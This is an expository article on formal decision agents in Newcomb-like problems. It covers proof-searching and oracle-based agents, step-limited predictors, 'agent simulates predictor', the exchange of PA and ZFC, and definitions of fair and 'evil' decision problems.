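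An assumption slightly weaker than soundness is enough for the agent. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) restates the agent as a formula of PA and shows that the agent never uses the chicken step if PA remains consistent after we add the axiom "PA is consistent". To see why, we can suppose that S's axioms describe how the oracle works and that the agent tests action 1 before action 2.

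- If S proved A() ≠ 1, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that A returns 1. S would be inconsistent.
- If S proved A() ≠ 2, it would have to prove that A never gets as far as testing action 2. That happens only if S proves A() ≠ 1, so S would prove its own inconsistency. A consistent system can do that, but it becomes inconsistent once we add the axiom that it is consistent.

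### Who can prove that the agent one-boxes

PA cannot prove the result of this argument, at least if the agent uses PA as its S. If PA proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the chicken step would make the agent return 2. The argument assumes that PA is sound, so it has to be made in a stronger system such as ZFC.

One reader of Slepnev's post thought this made the argument self-defeating, because any system that proves both the payoffs and the agent's choice must be unsound. That is true only of the system the agent consults. An agent could consult ZFC instead, but then we would have to assume ZFC is sound in order to show that the agent one-boxes.

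The two methods of prediction therefore differ for this agent even with unlimited time. A predictor that searches for proofs in PA will never find out what A does, but a predictor with its own halting oracle can run A's few steps and see that it returns 1.

Slepnev introduced the oracle mainly because it gives a clear meaning to "best action" in a world where only one action will ever happen. If S proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the one with the highest payoff. If some action has no provable payoff, his instruction is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A reader suggested treating unknown payoffs as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but did not want to call the result optimal. Unprovable payoffs often arise in games between players with different programs, and he had no good solution for those.

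### A causal reason to take one box

The agent one-boxes because both calls to A must return the same action. Under causal decision theory, this is not a reason to one-box, since neither call causes the other. But Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing if the predictor simulates the participant.

Neal thinks a predictor could predict a person's choice with almost perfect accuracy only by simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may never be possible. If functionalism is right, and consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. Someone deciding between the boxes could then not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated participant chooses before the predictor decides whether to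 fill the box, and that choice causes the box to be full or empty.

Suppose you assign probability q to being the simulation, and you want the real participant to get the money whichever of the two you are. If you are the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,

which holds whenever q is above 1/1001. If the predictor runs one simulation and you consider both possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more on average.

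Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistical patterns instead of simulation. Such a predictor might use participants' ages or the courses they took, and it could be accurate enough for the usual argument for one-boxing to apply. But it does not reproduce anyone's deliberation, so participants don't have to wonder whether they are being simulated. Neal also finds that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

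One could object that this changes the problem, because the participant is supposed to know that the box is already full or empty. Neal acknowledges the objection but thinks the case is still worth considering. His argument also depends on functionalism and on the simulated participant caring about the real one's money. Slepnev's agent needs neither assumption, but it must count a logical connection between two runs as a reason to act, which many causal decision theorists reject.

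### A predictor with a step limit

A real predictor cannot run a program forever. In 2012, Slepnev introduced the limited predictor problem, giving Wei Dai much of the credit. The predictor runs A for N steps and assumes that A two-boxes if it has not finished by then. The problem is the counterpart of ASP, where a weak predictor searches for proofs instead.

```
U():
    run A for at most N steps
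    if it has returned 1:   opaque = 1,000,000
    otherwise:              opaque = 0

    if A() = 1:   return opaque
    otherwise:    return opaque + 1,000
```

The second run of A, which makes the actual choice, has no time limit. The payoff depends on what A returns and on how long it takes:

| | A finishes within N steps | A takes more than N steps |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
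| A takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is wrong only about slow one-boxers, who get the lowest payoff. An agent that knows it has already used more than N steps should take both boxes.

The program "return 1" still wins. The difficulty is again to write a general agent that works out what to do from the code of U. N is part of that code, so the agent can read it. We can also assume that N is large enough for the agent to read the problem and identify its possible actions, since otherwise any agent that looks at the problem would fail.

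The agent with a halting oracle one-boxes if N is large enough. Slepnev assumes that the predictor can execute A's oracle calls along with the rest of its code. The oracle does all the difficult computation and answers immediately, so A needs only a limited number of steps.

For example, suppose A considers two actions and the four payoffs that can appear in Newcomb's problem. It makes at most two queries in the chicken step and eight about payoffs. If each query takes at most 10,000 steps to write out, A needs about 100,000 steps. With N = 1,000,000, S can prove from A's code that the predictor's run will finish. S then proves the same two payoffs as before, 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and the chicken step rules out any others.

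A larger N makes the questions slightly longer, because they have to include the code of U. But multiplying N by ten adds only one digit to that code, so the predictor's time limit grows much faster than the agent's running time.

If N is so small that S can prove A will not finish in time, S proves that one-boxing yields 0 and two-boxing yields 1,000. The agent then two-boxes, which is the best choice for a program that slow.

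### Why more time may not help a proof search

Without an oracle, the agent has to find the proofs itself. Suppose it checks all possible strings in order of length until it finds proofs of each action's payoff. Slepnev found that this method fails for most values of N, no matter how large N is.

This is because most large numbers have no short description. A number is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the number written in binary can print it. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2^90 descriptions shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a description.

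Suppose N is algorithmically random and has b binary digits.

1. The code of U has to specify N, which takes about b bits.
2. A proof about U has to state which program it is about, so it includes the code of U. With the rest of the code and the argument itself, the proof is longer than b bits.
3. There are 2^b − 1 strings shorter than b bits, and the agent tries all of them before it reaches a string that is long enough.
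4. The largest number with b binary digits is also 2^b − 1. Even if the agent needs only one step per string, it has used at least N steps before it reaches any useful proof.

With b = 100, for example, N is about 10^30. A predictor that runs a billion steps per second would need around 30 trillion years to reach its limit, but the agent is still too slow. If the proof needs another 1,000 bits for the rest of U and the argument, the agent has to try about 10^301 times as many strings as the predictor has steps. Doubling N does not help, because it adds one bit to the proof, which doubles the number of strings to try.

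By the time the agent finds its proofs, the predictor has already assumed two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so the agent can get at most $1,000.

An agent could avoid this by stopping its search early and taking a default action. If the default is one-boxing, the agent gets the million, but only by luck, because it would take the same default in a problem where that action was worse.

Slepnev's argument also depends on the agent finding the digits of N by trial and error, even though it has access to the code of U. An agent that started every candidate proof with a copy of this code would not have to guess those digits, so the count above would not apply to it. It would still have to search for the rest of the proof.

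### An agent that keeps track of its running time

Some enormous numbers have short descriptions. "10^(10^(10^4))" takes only a few symbols to write, but it stands for a 1 followed by 10^10,000 zeros. If U defines N in this way, a proof about U can be short even though the predictor's time limit is enormous.

Slepnev designed an agent for this case by modifying his earlier oracle-free agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*. The earlier agent first finds payoff proofs, the longest of which has length L, and then guards against spurious ones with a second search up to length 10^L.

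In the limited predictor problem, that agent would need a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000". This is true only if A finishes within N steps, so the proof would have to show how long A takes. But that depends on when A's search finds a proof, and a proof that wrote out the whole search would be longer than any the search covers. There might be a shorter proof, but it isn't obvious that one exists.

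The modified agent makes its running time part of the premise. It looks for proofs of sentences such as:

*If A() = 1 and A takes fewer than g(L) steps, then U() = 1,000,000.*

Here g(L) is an upper limit on how long the agent takes in total if its proofs have length L. The agent can calculate this limit because it knows how many strings its searches cover. If N is larger than g(L), the sentence has a simple proof:

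1. Suppose that A returns 1 and takes fewer than g(L) steps.
2. g(L) is smaller than N, so A finishes before the predictor stops running it.
3. The predictor therefore sees A return 1 and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box.
4. A takes only the opaque box, so U returns 1,000,000.

A similar proof shows that two-boxing pays 1,000. As before, the second search protects these proofs against spurious ones. The agent then returns 1 in fewer than g(L) steps, which makes both parts of the premise true.

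The agent needs a huge amount of time for this. Suppose the longest proof has 1,000 symbols, each from an alphabet of 50. The second search then covers about 50^(10^1,000) strings, each up to 10^1,000 symbols long. That number has about 1.7 × 10^1,000 digits, but it is far below the N in the example above, so the agent one-boxes in time.

| N | Length of the proof | Strings the agent tries | In time? |
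|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 10^30 | More than 100 bits | More than N | No |
| Random, about 10^301 | More than 1,000 bits | More than N | No |
| 10^(10^(10^4)) | 1,000 symbols | About 50^(10^1,000) | Yes |

A short description of N is not enough by itself, because 10^30 is easy to write down but this agent needs far more steps than that. Slepnev's guarantee covers values of N larger than g(L), such as those that U defines with three or more stacked exponentials. No physical predictor could run a program for that long.

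The agent uses much of this time to guard against spurious proofs. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* asked why the second search has to go as far as 10^L when just past L seemed enough. Slepnev agreed that the shorter search should work in practice, and said the wide margin was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to analyse. If the same change works here, the agent in the example would try only about 10^1,700 strings, and two stacked exponentials would be enough to define a suitable N.

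Nesov defended the wide margin. If the agent searches only slightly past L, there may be another proof, only a few symbols longer, that gives the same action a different payoff, and the agent would have little reason to trust the shorter proof over the longer one. Searching further takes more time, which the agent may not have against a predictor with a step limit.

### Running time as something an agent chooses

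In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, thinking longer doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. Neal requires that participants have ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, so that nothing they think can affect what is inside. The agent in the limited predictor problem also has unlimited time to choose. But a program that thinks for a long time when it chooses also does so when the predictor runs it. An agent that uses the extra time to check that one-boxing is right may therefore find the box empty.

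UDT was originally meant for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides. Slepnev's agent shows that a program can handle other facts about itself in the same way. It can work out how the payoff depends on both its output and its running time, choose the best combination, and then produce that output in that time. Slepnev compares writing such a program to quining, because the program has to correctly determine how long it has been running. He suggests that a program could treat its memory use in the same way.

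The limited predictor problem is relatively easy because the agent only has to finish before some deadline, so it never loses anything by returning the same answer sooner. If the predictor instead filled the opaque box only when A was still running after N steps and then took one box, the agent would have to waste time on purpose. A problem could also reward programs that run for an even number of steps. Slepnev thought that a sufficiently clever program could handle some problems like these, but his agent was not designed for them.

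In game theory, *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes games in which each player chooses a program and the payoff can depend on the programs' outputs and running times. In one example, a player has to say whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and giving up pays $1. The player should always work out the answer if computing is free, but if computing has a cost, the player should give up once the number is so long that working out the answer costs more than the extra dollar for being correct.

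The limited predictor problem fits this description because the four payoffs in its table depend on A's output and running time. In the prime number game, each additional step can make the player slightly worse off, whereas a one-boxer facing the limited predictor loses nothing for the first N steps and $1,000,000 on the next one.

Halpern and Pass also assume that players already know how long each program takes, and they do not count the computation needed to work out which program is best. On those assumptions, the limited predictor problem is trivial, because the player can choose "return 1". Slepnev's agent has to find the best action while the predictor is counting its steps. It can take too long to discover that one-boxing is the right choice, and so fail where a one-line program would have succeeded.

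## A predictor that searches for proofs, faced by an agent that trusts it

A predictor that uses proofs can face an agent with less computing time but stronger axioms. Suppose the predictor P searches all the proofs of PA, with no time limit, while the agent searches only the proofs of ZFC up to some length N. As usual, the world program U fills the opaque box if P returns 1. The agent is too slow to repeat the predictor's search. But ZFC proves that PA is sound, so before the agent has worked out its choice, it can prove that the prediction will match that choice. The agent then takes one box and gets the million.

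```
P():
    for every proof in PA, shortest first:
        if it is a proof of "A() = 1":   return 1
        if it is a proof of "A() = 2":   return 2
    if there is no such proof:           return 2

A():
    for u = 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        for a = 2, then 1:
            if ZFC has a proof of length at most N of
            "if A() = a then U() = u":
                return a
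    return 2
```

In general, P would need a halting oracle to reach its last line, because an ordinary computer that finds no proof keeps searching. That line doesn't matter against this agent, because A checks a finite number of strings and stops, so PA proves what A returns and P's search ends.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes several versions of the problem, including this one. In another, both searches have a length limit, and the predictor's limit is much higher. In a third, neither search has a limit.

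### The lemma

The agent's reasoning depends on the following lemma.

*ZFC proves "A() = 1 if and only if PA proves A() = 1", and its proof is only about log N symbols long.*

**If PA proves A() = 1, then A() = 1.** ZFC proves this direction for any program A, without determining what A outputs, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it also proves A() = 1.

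**If A() = 1, then PA proves A() = 1.** If A returns 1, its execution trace (the step-by-step record of its run) is finite, so PA can check each step and conclude that A() = 1. ZFC proves this implication without writing out the PA proof, and PA can prove it too. The implication is the simplest case of a result in *Topological interpretations of provability logic* (2012), which covers every sentence of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". "A() = 1" has that form because it means that some number codes a finished run of A with output 1.

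The proof of the lemma is short because both arguments work for every N. ZFC can prove the general statement and then substitute the actual value of N, which adds about as many symbols as N has digits. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, makes the same observation about consistency: if one system proves that another is consistent, the first needs only about log n symbols to prove that the second has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n.

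The lemma also holds with 2 in place of 1. The agent needs both versions because P stops at the first proof it finds about either action. If A returns 1, PA proves A() = 1 and does not prove A() = 2, so P returns 1. If A returns 2, P returns 2 for the same reason. ZFC therefore proves that P() = A(), and from the code of U it obtains two payoffs:

- If A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000.
- If A() = 2, then U() = 1,000.

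### The agent's search, payoff by payoff

If ZFC is consistent and N is large enough, the agent's search goes as follows.

1. **Two-boxing for $1,001,000.** If ZFC had a proof of this within length N, the agent would return 2, and ZFC could prove that by writing out the run. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. The two payoffs conflict, so ZFC would prove that the agent does not return 2. ZFC would be inconsistent, so there is no such proof.
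2. **One-boxing for $1,001,000.** Such a proof would make the agent return 1. Since ZFC proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent does not return 1. Again there is no such proof.
3. **Two-boxing for $1,000,000.** This fails for the same reason as two-boxing for $1,001,000.
4. **One-boxing for $1,000,000.** ZFC has a proof of this, about log N symbols long. The agent finds it and returns 1, without ever testing the payoffs of $1,000 and $0.

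The agent's run is now complete, so PA has a proof that A() = 1. The predictor finds the proof and fills the opaque box, and U returns 1,000,000.

N does not have to be enormous. Suppose the proof takes 10,000 symbols plus another 100 for each digit of N. Then N = 11,000 is enough, because it has five digits and the proof therefore takes 10,500 symbols. Raising the limit often did not help in the limited predictor problem, but it helps here because N now limits the agent's own search and the proof hardly grows with N.

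As in the five-and-ten problem, testing payoffs from best to worst keeps the agent from proving what it will choose, so it never learns what is in the box before it chooses. It can prove only that the prediction and the choice agree, which is enough to compare the payoffs. The result depends on which side has the stronger axioms. If the agent and the predictor exchange formal systems, the agent takes both boxes.

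### A finished run as a proof

A program's trace can be turned into a proof. For a program that counts from 0 to 3 and then returns 1, the proof states that the counter is 0 at the start, 1 after one step, 2 after two steps and 3 after three, and that the program then returns 1. Each line follows from the one before by the program's rules and simple addition. A reader of *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* remarked that the proof does not even require induction.

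The lemma's original proof put the length of the trace proof at a constant times the number of steps. A reader pointed out that this is too low if length means the number of symbols. The obvious proof describes the machine's entire memory after every step. After t steps, the machine may have filled t cells, so the descriptions for a run of a million steps could take about 500 billion symbols. The reader still expected the length to be polynomial in the running time and called the correction unimportant.

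The lemma needs only that the proof exists. The proof's length matters when the predictor's search also has a limit. With N = 1,000 and an alphabet of 50 symbols, the agent has to try about 10^1,700 strings before it can rule out the higher payoffs, so a predictor that relies on the trace needs a limit above that. The reader's correction adds relatively little here, because a proof search can reuse the same memory for each string, which keeps the descriptions short.

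Slepnev's one-boxing agent uses a halting oracle to find out what a formal system proves. In *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, he does the reverse, using an imagined oracle for provability in PA to find out whether a program halts. We ask the oracle whether PA proves that the program halts. If the program does halt, PA has what he calls a "long and boring proof" of this, so if the oracle answers no, the program runs forever. If the oracle answers yes, the program halts, provided that PA proves no false sentences of this kind.

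The argument does not need PA to prove that a search for contradictions in PA runs forever, which one reader objected that PA cannot do. It is enough that PA has no proof that the search halts. According to another reader, the argument requires a formal system that proves every true statement that a particular run is correct and never falsely proves that a program halts. These requirements correspond to the two directions of the lemma.

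*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is a proof of what the program does. The paper also constructs a program whose behaviour has no proof within a given length. We can adapt this program to Newcomb's problem as an agent that searches for a proof of length at most k that it will one-box. The agent two-boxes if it finds such a proof and one-boxes otherwise.

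A proof of that length would make the agent two-box, so a sound system has none. The agent's search therefore fails and it one-boxes. A predictor that runs the agent to the end sees this and fills the opaque box. A predictor that searches for proofs with the same limit k finds none, so it predicts two-boxing by default and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $0. The predictions differ because the full trace of the agent's run, which proves that it one-boxes, is longer than k.

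The predictor that faces the ZFC agent probably has no shortcut to a short proof either. If ZFC had a contradiction somewhat shorter than N, ZFC would prove within length N that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent would take both boxes. So adding a few lines to a PA proof that the agent one-boxes gives a PA proof that ZFC has no contradiction of length up to about N.

Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial in N bounds the length of such proofs when, as here, the system they are about proves the consistency of the system they are written in. He warns that this would be extremely difficult to prove, because it implies P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems have solutions easy to check but hard to find. If he is right, PA needs very long proofs to predict this agent, while ZFC needs only about log N symbols to show that the prediction will be correct.

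### More axioms instead of more computing time

Jessica Taylor had the idea for a version in which neither side has a limit on proof length. The agent now uses a halting oracle to find out which sentences ZFC proves at all. A predictor that uses PA would never find a proof that this agent one-boxes. The agent one-boxes partly because ZFC has no proof of a higher payoff, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would also prove that ZFC is consistent.

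The solution is to give the predictor more axioms. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number n has property φ", where a finite calculation can check whether any particular n has φ. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, because it states that no number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. "This program never halts" is also a Π1 sentence. PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 sentence added as an axiom.

No computer can list these axioms, but a halting oracle can recognise them. For any Π1 sentence, we can write a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first counterexample. The sentence is true if the program never halts. A proof in PA+Π1 can therefore use an axiom wherever a program would query a halting oracle and get the answer "never halts".

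The predictor needs a second-level oracle to find out what PA+Π1 proves. This oracle determines whether a program that uses an ordinary halting oracle will halt. Systems such as PA+Π1 are standard in logic. *Provability Models* (2025) uses [n] for provability in PA plus all true Πn sentences, so [1] is provability in PA+Π1. A higher n allows more complicated sentences. The paper traces the logic of these operators to work by Japaridze in 1985.

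The lemma now covers any sentence φ built from Π1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not":

*ZFC proves "φ if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ".*

ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, because the natural numbers satisfy the axioms of PA and every true Π1 sentence. This gives one direction. For the other, suppose φ is true.

1. Rewrite φ as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a conjunction of Π1 sentences and negations of Π1 sentences.
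2. Since φ is true, at least one alternative is true.
3. Every Π1 sentence in that alternative is true, so it is an axiom of PA+Π1.
4. Every negation in it states that some number is a counterexample. Such a number exists, and PA can check it by calculation.
5. PA+Π1 therefore proves the whole alternative, and so proves φ.

The sentence "A() = 1" has the required form, because the agent's choice depends only on which sentences about payoffs ZFC proves, and "ZFC does not prove this sentence" is a Π1 sentence. *Topological interpretations of provability logic* gives a general result that includes the trace direction of both lemmas. The result covers finished runs of ordinary programs at level 0 and combinations of Π1 sentences at level 1.

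The rest of the argument is unchanged. ZFC proves that the prediction matches the choice, so it proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent one-boxes. PA+Π1 then proves that the agent one-boxes, the second-level oracle reports this to the predictor, and the predictor fills the box.

The agent does not need the full strength of ZFC for this. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* suggests adding to PA only axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. One would then have to show separately that this system proves PA+Π1 sound.

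## A weaker predictor that proves, faced by an agent that can simulate it

If the agent and predictor from the last section swap formal systems, the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor then has the stronger axioms, and the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses. Gary Drescher described this situation in April 2010 and called it "agent simulates predictor" (ASP). He distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had been discussing, in which agents with a lot of computing power did worse than agents with less.

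Drescher's predictor can't run the agent in detail. It knows in general terms the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The prediction now has probability 1, whichever action the agent supposes it will take.
3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing for any fixed prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.
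4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, because it holds for either prediction. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation is accurate and the prediction is correct, though some readers thought the problem contradicted itself because the agent treats the prediction as settled while the predictor bases it on what the agent will do. The program "return 1" would get $1,000,000, since even a weak predictor can prove what that program does.

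### Slepnev's version with limited proofs

In May 2011, Slepnev published a formal version. The agent searches proofs in a system S up to length M. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but its system has an additional axiom stating that S is consistent.

```
P():
    for every proof of length at most N in S + "S is consistent":
        if it is a proof of "A() = 1":   return 1
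        if it is a proof of "A() = 2":   return 2

A():
    for every proof of length at most M in S:
        if it proves "if A() = a, then U() = u":   record a and u
    return the action with the highest recorded payoff
```

M has to be large enough for the agent's proofs to include a transcript of the predictor's search. Suppose N is 10,000 and the proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols. The predictor may then have to check about 10^17,000 strings, so M = 10^20,000 would be ample.

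The predictor can prove that the agent two-boxes. Let X be the amount in the opaque box, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.

1. The agent's search covers a transcript of the predictor's run, so the agent finds a proof of what X is.
2. It therefore finds proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. It must then have found another proof, according to which one-boxing pays at least X + $1,000.
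4. S now proves two different payoffs for one-boxing, so it proves that the agent does not one-box.
5. But the agent does one-box, and S can prove this by writing out the agent's run. S is therefore inconsistent.
6. The predictor's additional axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

This argument works without determining X, so the predictor can prove what the agent will do before settling its own prediction. The proof is also short, because it contains M only as a number, and a number such as 10^20,000 takes few symbols to write. If N is large enough to cover the proof, P finds it and returns 2, so the opaque box is empty. Slepnev did not specify what P does if it finds no proof, but that does not affect this case.

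One reader asked why a UDT agent wouldn't one-box anyway. A UDT agent picks its policy before considering its observations, so it might take only the opaque box even after seeing that it is empty, because agents with this policy tend to find it full. Slepnev replied that the existing versions of UDT would need a proof that one-boxing leads to a prediction of one-boxing. They don't find one, because an agent that is still searching does not know that it will use only a small part of its computing power. In Wei Dai's terms, UDT is updateless about what it observes but not about the logical facts it works out. The predictor can therefore expect the agent to simulate it and act on the result.

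### PA and ZFC exchanged

LaVictoire's version swaps the two systems from the previous section. The predictor searches the proofs of ZFC up to length N, and the agent searches the proofs of PA without limit, which requires a halting oracle.

```
P():
    for every proof in ZFC of length at most N:
        if it is a proof of "A() = 1":   return 1
        if it is a proof of "A() = 2":   return 2
    return 2

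A():
    for u = 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        for a = 2, then 1:
            if PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u":   return a
    return 2
```

The earlier lemma now applies to the predictor, because the predictor's search is the one that is sure to end. ZFC proves that P returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it does, and likewise for 2. ZFC can then consider both possible predictions:

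- If P returns 1, PA proves this, so it also proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. That is the first sentence the agent tests, and the agent takes both boxes.
- If P returns 2, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0. ZFC knows that PA is sound, so it can rule out proofs of higher payoffs as in the previous section. The agent gets as far as $1,000 and takes both boxes.

ZFC therefore has a short proof that A() = 2. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

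| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to length N | PA, without limit | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to length N | $1,000 |

In *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, the agent still takes both boxes, even without any limits on length. The predictor uses a halting oracle to find out what ZFC proves, and the agent uses a second-level oracle to find out what PA+Π1 proves. The predictor still has the stronger axioms, while the agent has more computational power.

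In both versions the agent considers one-boxing but proves that it pays $0. The predictor's run is a finite calculation, so PA proves that it ended in 2 and that the opaque box is empty. The ZFC agent of the previous section could prove that its choice and the prediction agree, so for that agent one-boxing implied a full box. PA can't prove this about a predictor that uses ZFC, because that would require ruling out that ZFC proves something false about the agent. The PA agent therefore evaluates one-boxing as a case in which the predictor has made a mistake. The agent in *Troll Bridge* reasons similarly when it takes crossing to mean that its own axioms are inconsistent.

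### A game in which the simulated player gains

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the weaker player, unlike the predictor in ASP, can gain from its prediction. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can fully simulate the human.

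The human does not know how UDT works, but has heard that it predicts very well. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any other number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | $3 | $7 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise $0 | $0 |

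The human can't count on getting more than $9. If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

A program that always writes 5 and can't predict anyone would do better than the UDT agent against a human who has read its code. The human's best reply to it is 5, which gives each player $5. The UDT agent gets less because the human knows it will adapt to whatever they write. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage and find it unsatisfactory that better predictive power can harm an agent.

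They credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post on ASP. A commenter in the discussion *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* could not find it there, and believed they had been the first to present it as a difficulty for UDT. The commenter thought that Drescher had distilled ASP from this game, which was meant to capture something about real bargaining. Others were less troubled by the outcome. One replied that such outcomes are a normal part of dealing with other agents, and that in some games being too rational gives the other players a reason to remove you.

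### Whether the extra axiom is an unfair advantage

A reader of Slepnev's version objected that the predictor's system, T, has an axiom about the agent's system, S, while S has none about T. Giving S such an axiom too, for fairness, would make both systems inconsistent.

1. Suppose S proves that T is consistent, and T proves that S is consistent.
2. If S were inconsistent, T could check the proof of the contradiction, and so prove that S is inconsistent.
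3. T would then contradict its own theorem that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too.
4. S can carry out lines 2 and 3 itself. It therefore proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent".
5. S also proves that T is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

The same argument applies to T, so at most one of two consistent systems can vouch for the other in this way. The reader added that if neither does, the predictor won't find a proof of what the agent does. The derivation above would stop at line 6.

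The objection shows that the agent's computing power alone doesn't explain its loss in the formal versions, because the predictor's axiom is also necessary. But the axiom isn't an odd assumption for a predictor to make. People who study a program from outside usually assume its axioms are consistent, although the program can't prove this about itself. Drescher's informal predictor has the same kind of knowledge when it relies on a general understanding of the agent.

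### What makes a decision problem fair

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because a problem can reward agents simply for using a different theory. For example, a predictor might pay only agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Defenders of one-boxing have to explain why Newcomb's problem isn't like this. They usually answer that its payoff depends only on what the agent decides or is predicted to decide, not on how the agent reaches the decision. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* examines whether the same defence works for ASP, where the predictor can only follow agents that are simple enough.

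Benja Fallenstein gave an exact version of this idea in a post that *A primer on provability logic* dates to January 2015. Provability logic studies what follows from the basic properties of the box □, including Löb's theorem. Fallenstein calls a problem fair if this logic proves that any two agents that take the same actions get the same outcome. This is easy to show if the agent's action never appears inside a box in the problem's definition. The simple program version of Newcomb's problem is fair because U uses only what A returns.

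A predictor that looks for a proof puts the agent's action inside a box, and two sentences can both be true while PA proves only one of them. Consider a predictor that fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Suppose it meets two agents:

- The first always one-boxes. PA proves this, so the agent gets $1,000,000.
- The second uses a halting oracle to check whether PA is consistent. It one-boxes if so and two-boxes if not. PA is consistent, so this agent also one-boxes, but PA can't prove that. The agent gets $0.

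The two agents take the same action but get different payoffs, so the problem is unfair by Fallenstein's definition. ASP is the same kind of problem, because its predictor also acts on what it can prove about the agent.

A commenter in *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* came to a similar conclusion from three classes of fair problems defined for UDT: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The classes are essentially equivalent, and ASP fits none of them. The commenter had not found such a class for ordinary programs without oracles and considered this an open question. Another commenter pointed to a wider notion of fairness that includes ASP. If the problem repeats many times and the predictor learns from earlier rounds, the predictor will eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever the agent's source code is.

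### "Evil" problems

Fallenstein's definition also gives a way to test whether fairness is enough for a good decision theory to succeed. An argument by a forum user called drnickbone suggests that it isn't, because for every decision theory there is a fair problem in which that theory does worse than some simple alternative. Fallenstein proved this in provability logic for theories that reason about the problem through proofs.

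Let T be any such theory. The "evil" problem for T works out what an agent using T would do in this very problem, and pays more to any agent that does something else:

```
U():
    if A() = T():   return 5
    otherwise:      return 10
```

T() stands for the action T recommends in this U. T reads the code of U without running it, and a fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that T() has a definite value.

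Suppose this value is 1. Every agent that takes action 1 gets 5, and every agent that takes action 2 gets 10. The payoff doesn't depend on how an agent reached its choice, so the problem is fair by the definition. But an agent that uses T always takes the action T recommends, so it gets 5, while the program "return 2" gets 10. If T recommended 2 instead, "return 1" would get 10.

So even if ASP were left out as unfair, no single theory of this kind could always solve the remaining problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a later defence of functional decision theory (a close relative of UDT), argues that critics of "fair problems" hold this theory to a standard they would never apply to any other way of making decisions. The evil problems partly support this argument, since every theory in Fallenstein's framework has one.

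Some of this failure is just a lack of information. One commenter on such problems argued that the agent that does better merely knows something the other doesn't, and isn't wiser. If T's agent could learn the result of the longer calculation, it would do equally well. Consistent with this, Fallenstein also showed that for every provably fair problem in this framework, adding some finite set of true axioms to PA lets proof-based UDT make the best choice. In the evil problem for UDT with PA, one such axiom could state which action UDT with PA takes. An agent with this axiom can take the other action, though UDT with the extended theory has an evil problem of its own.

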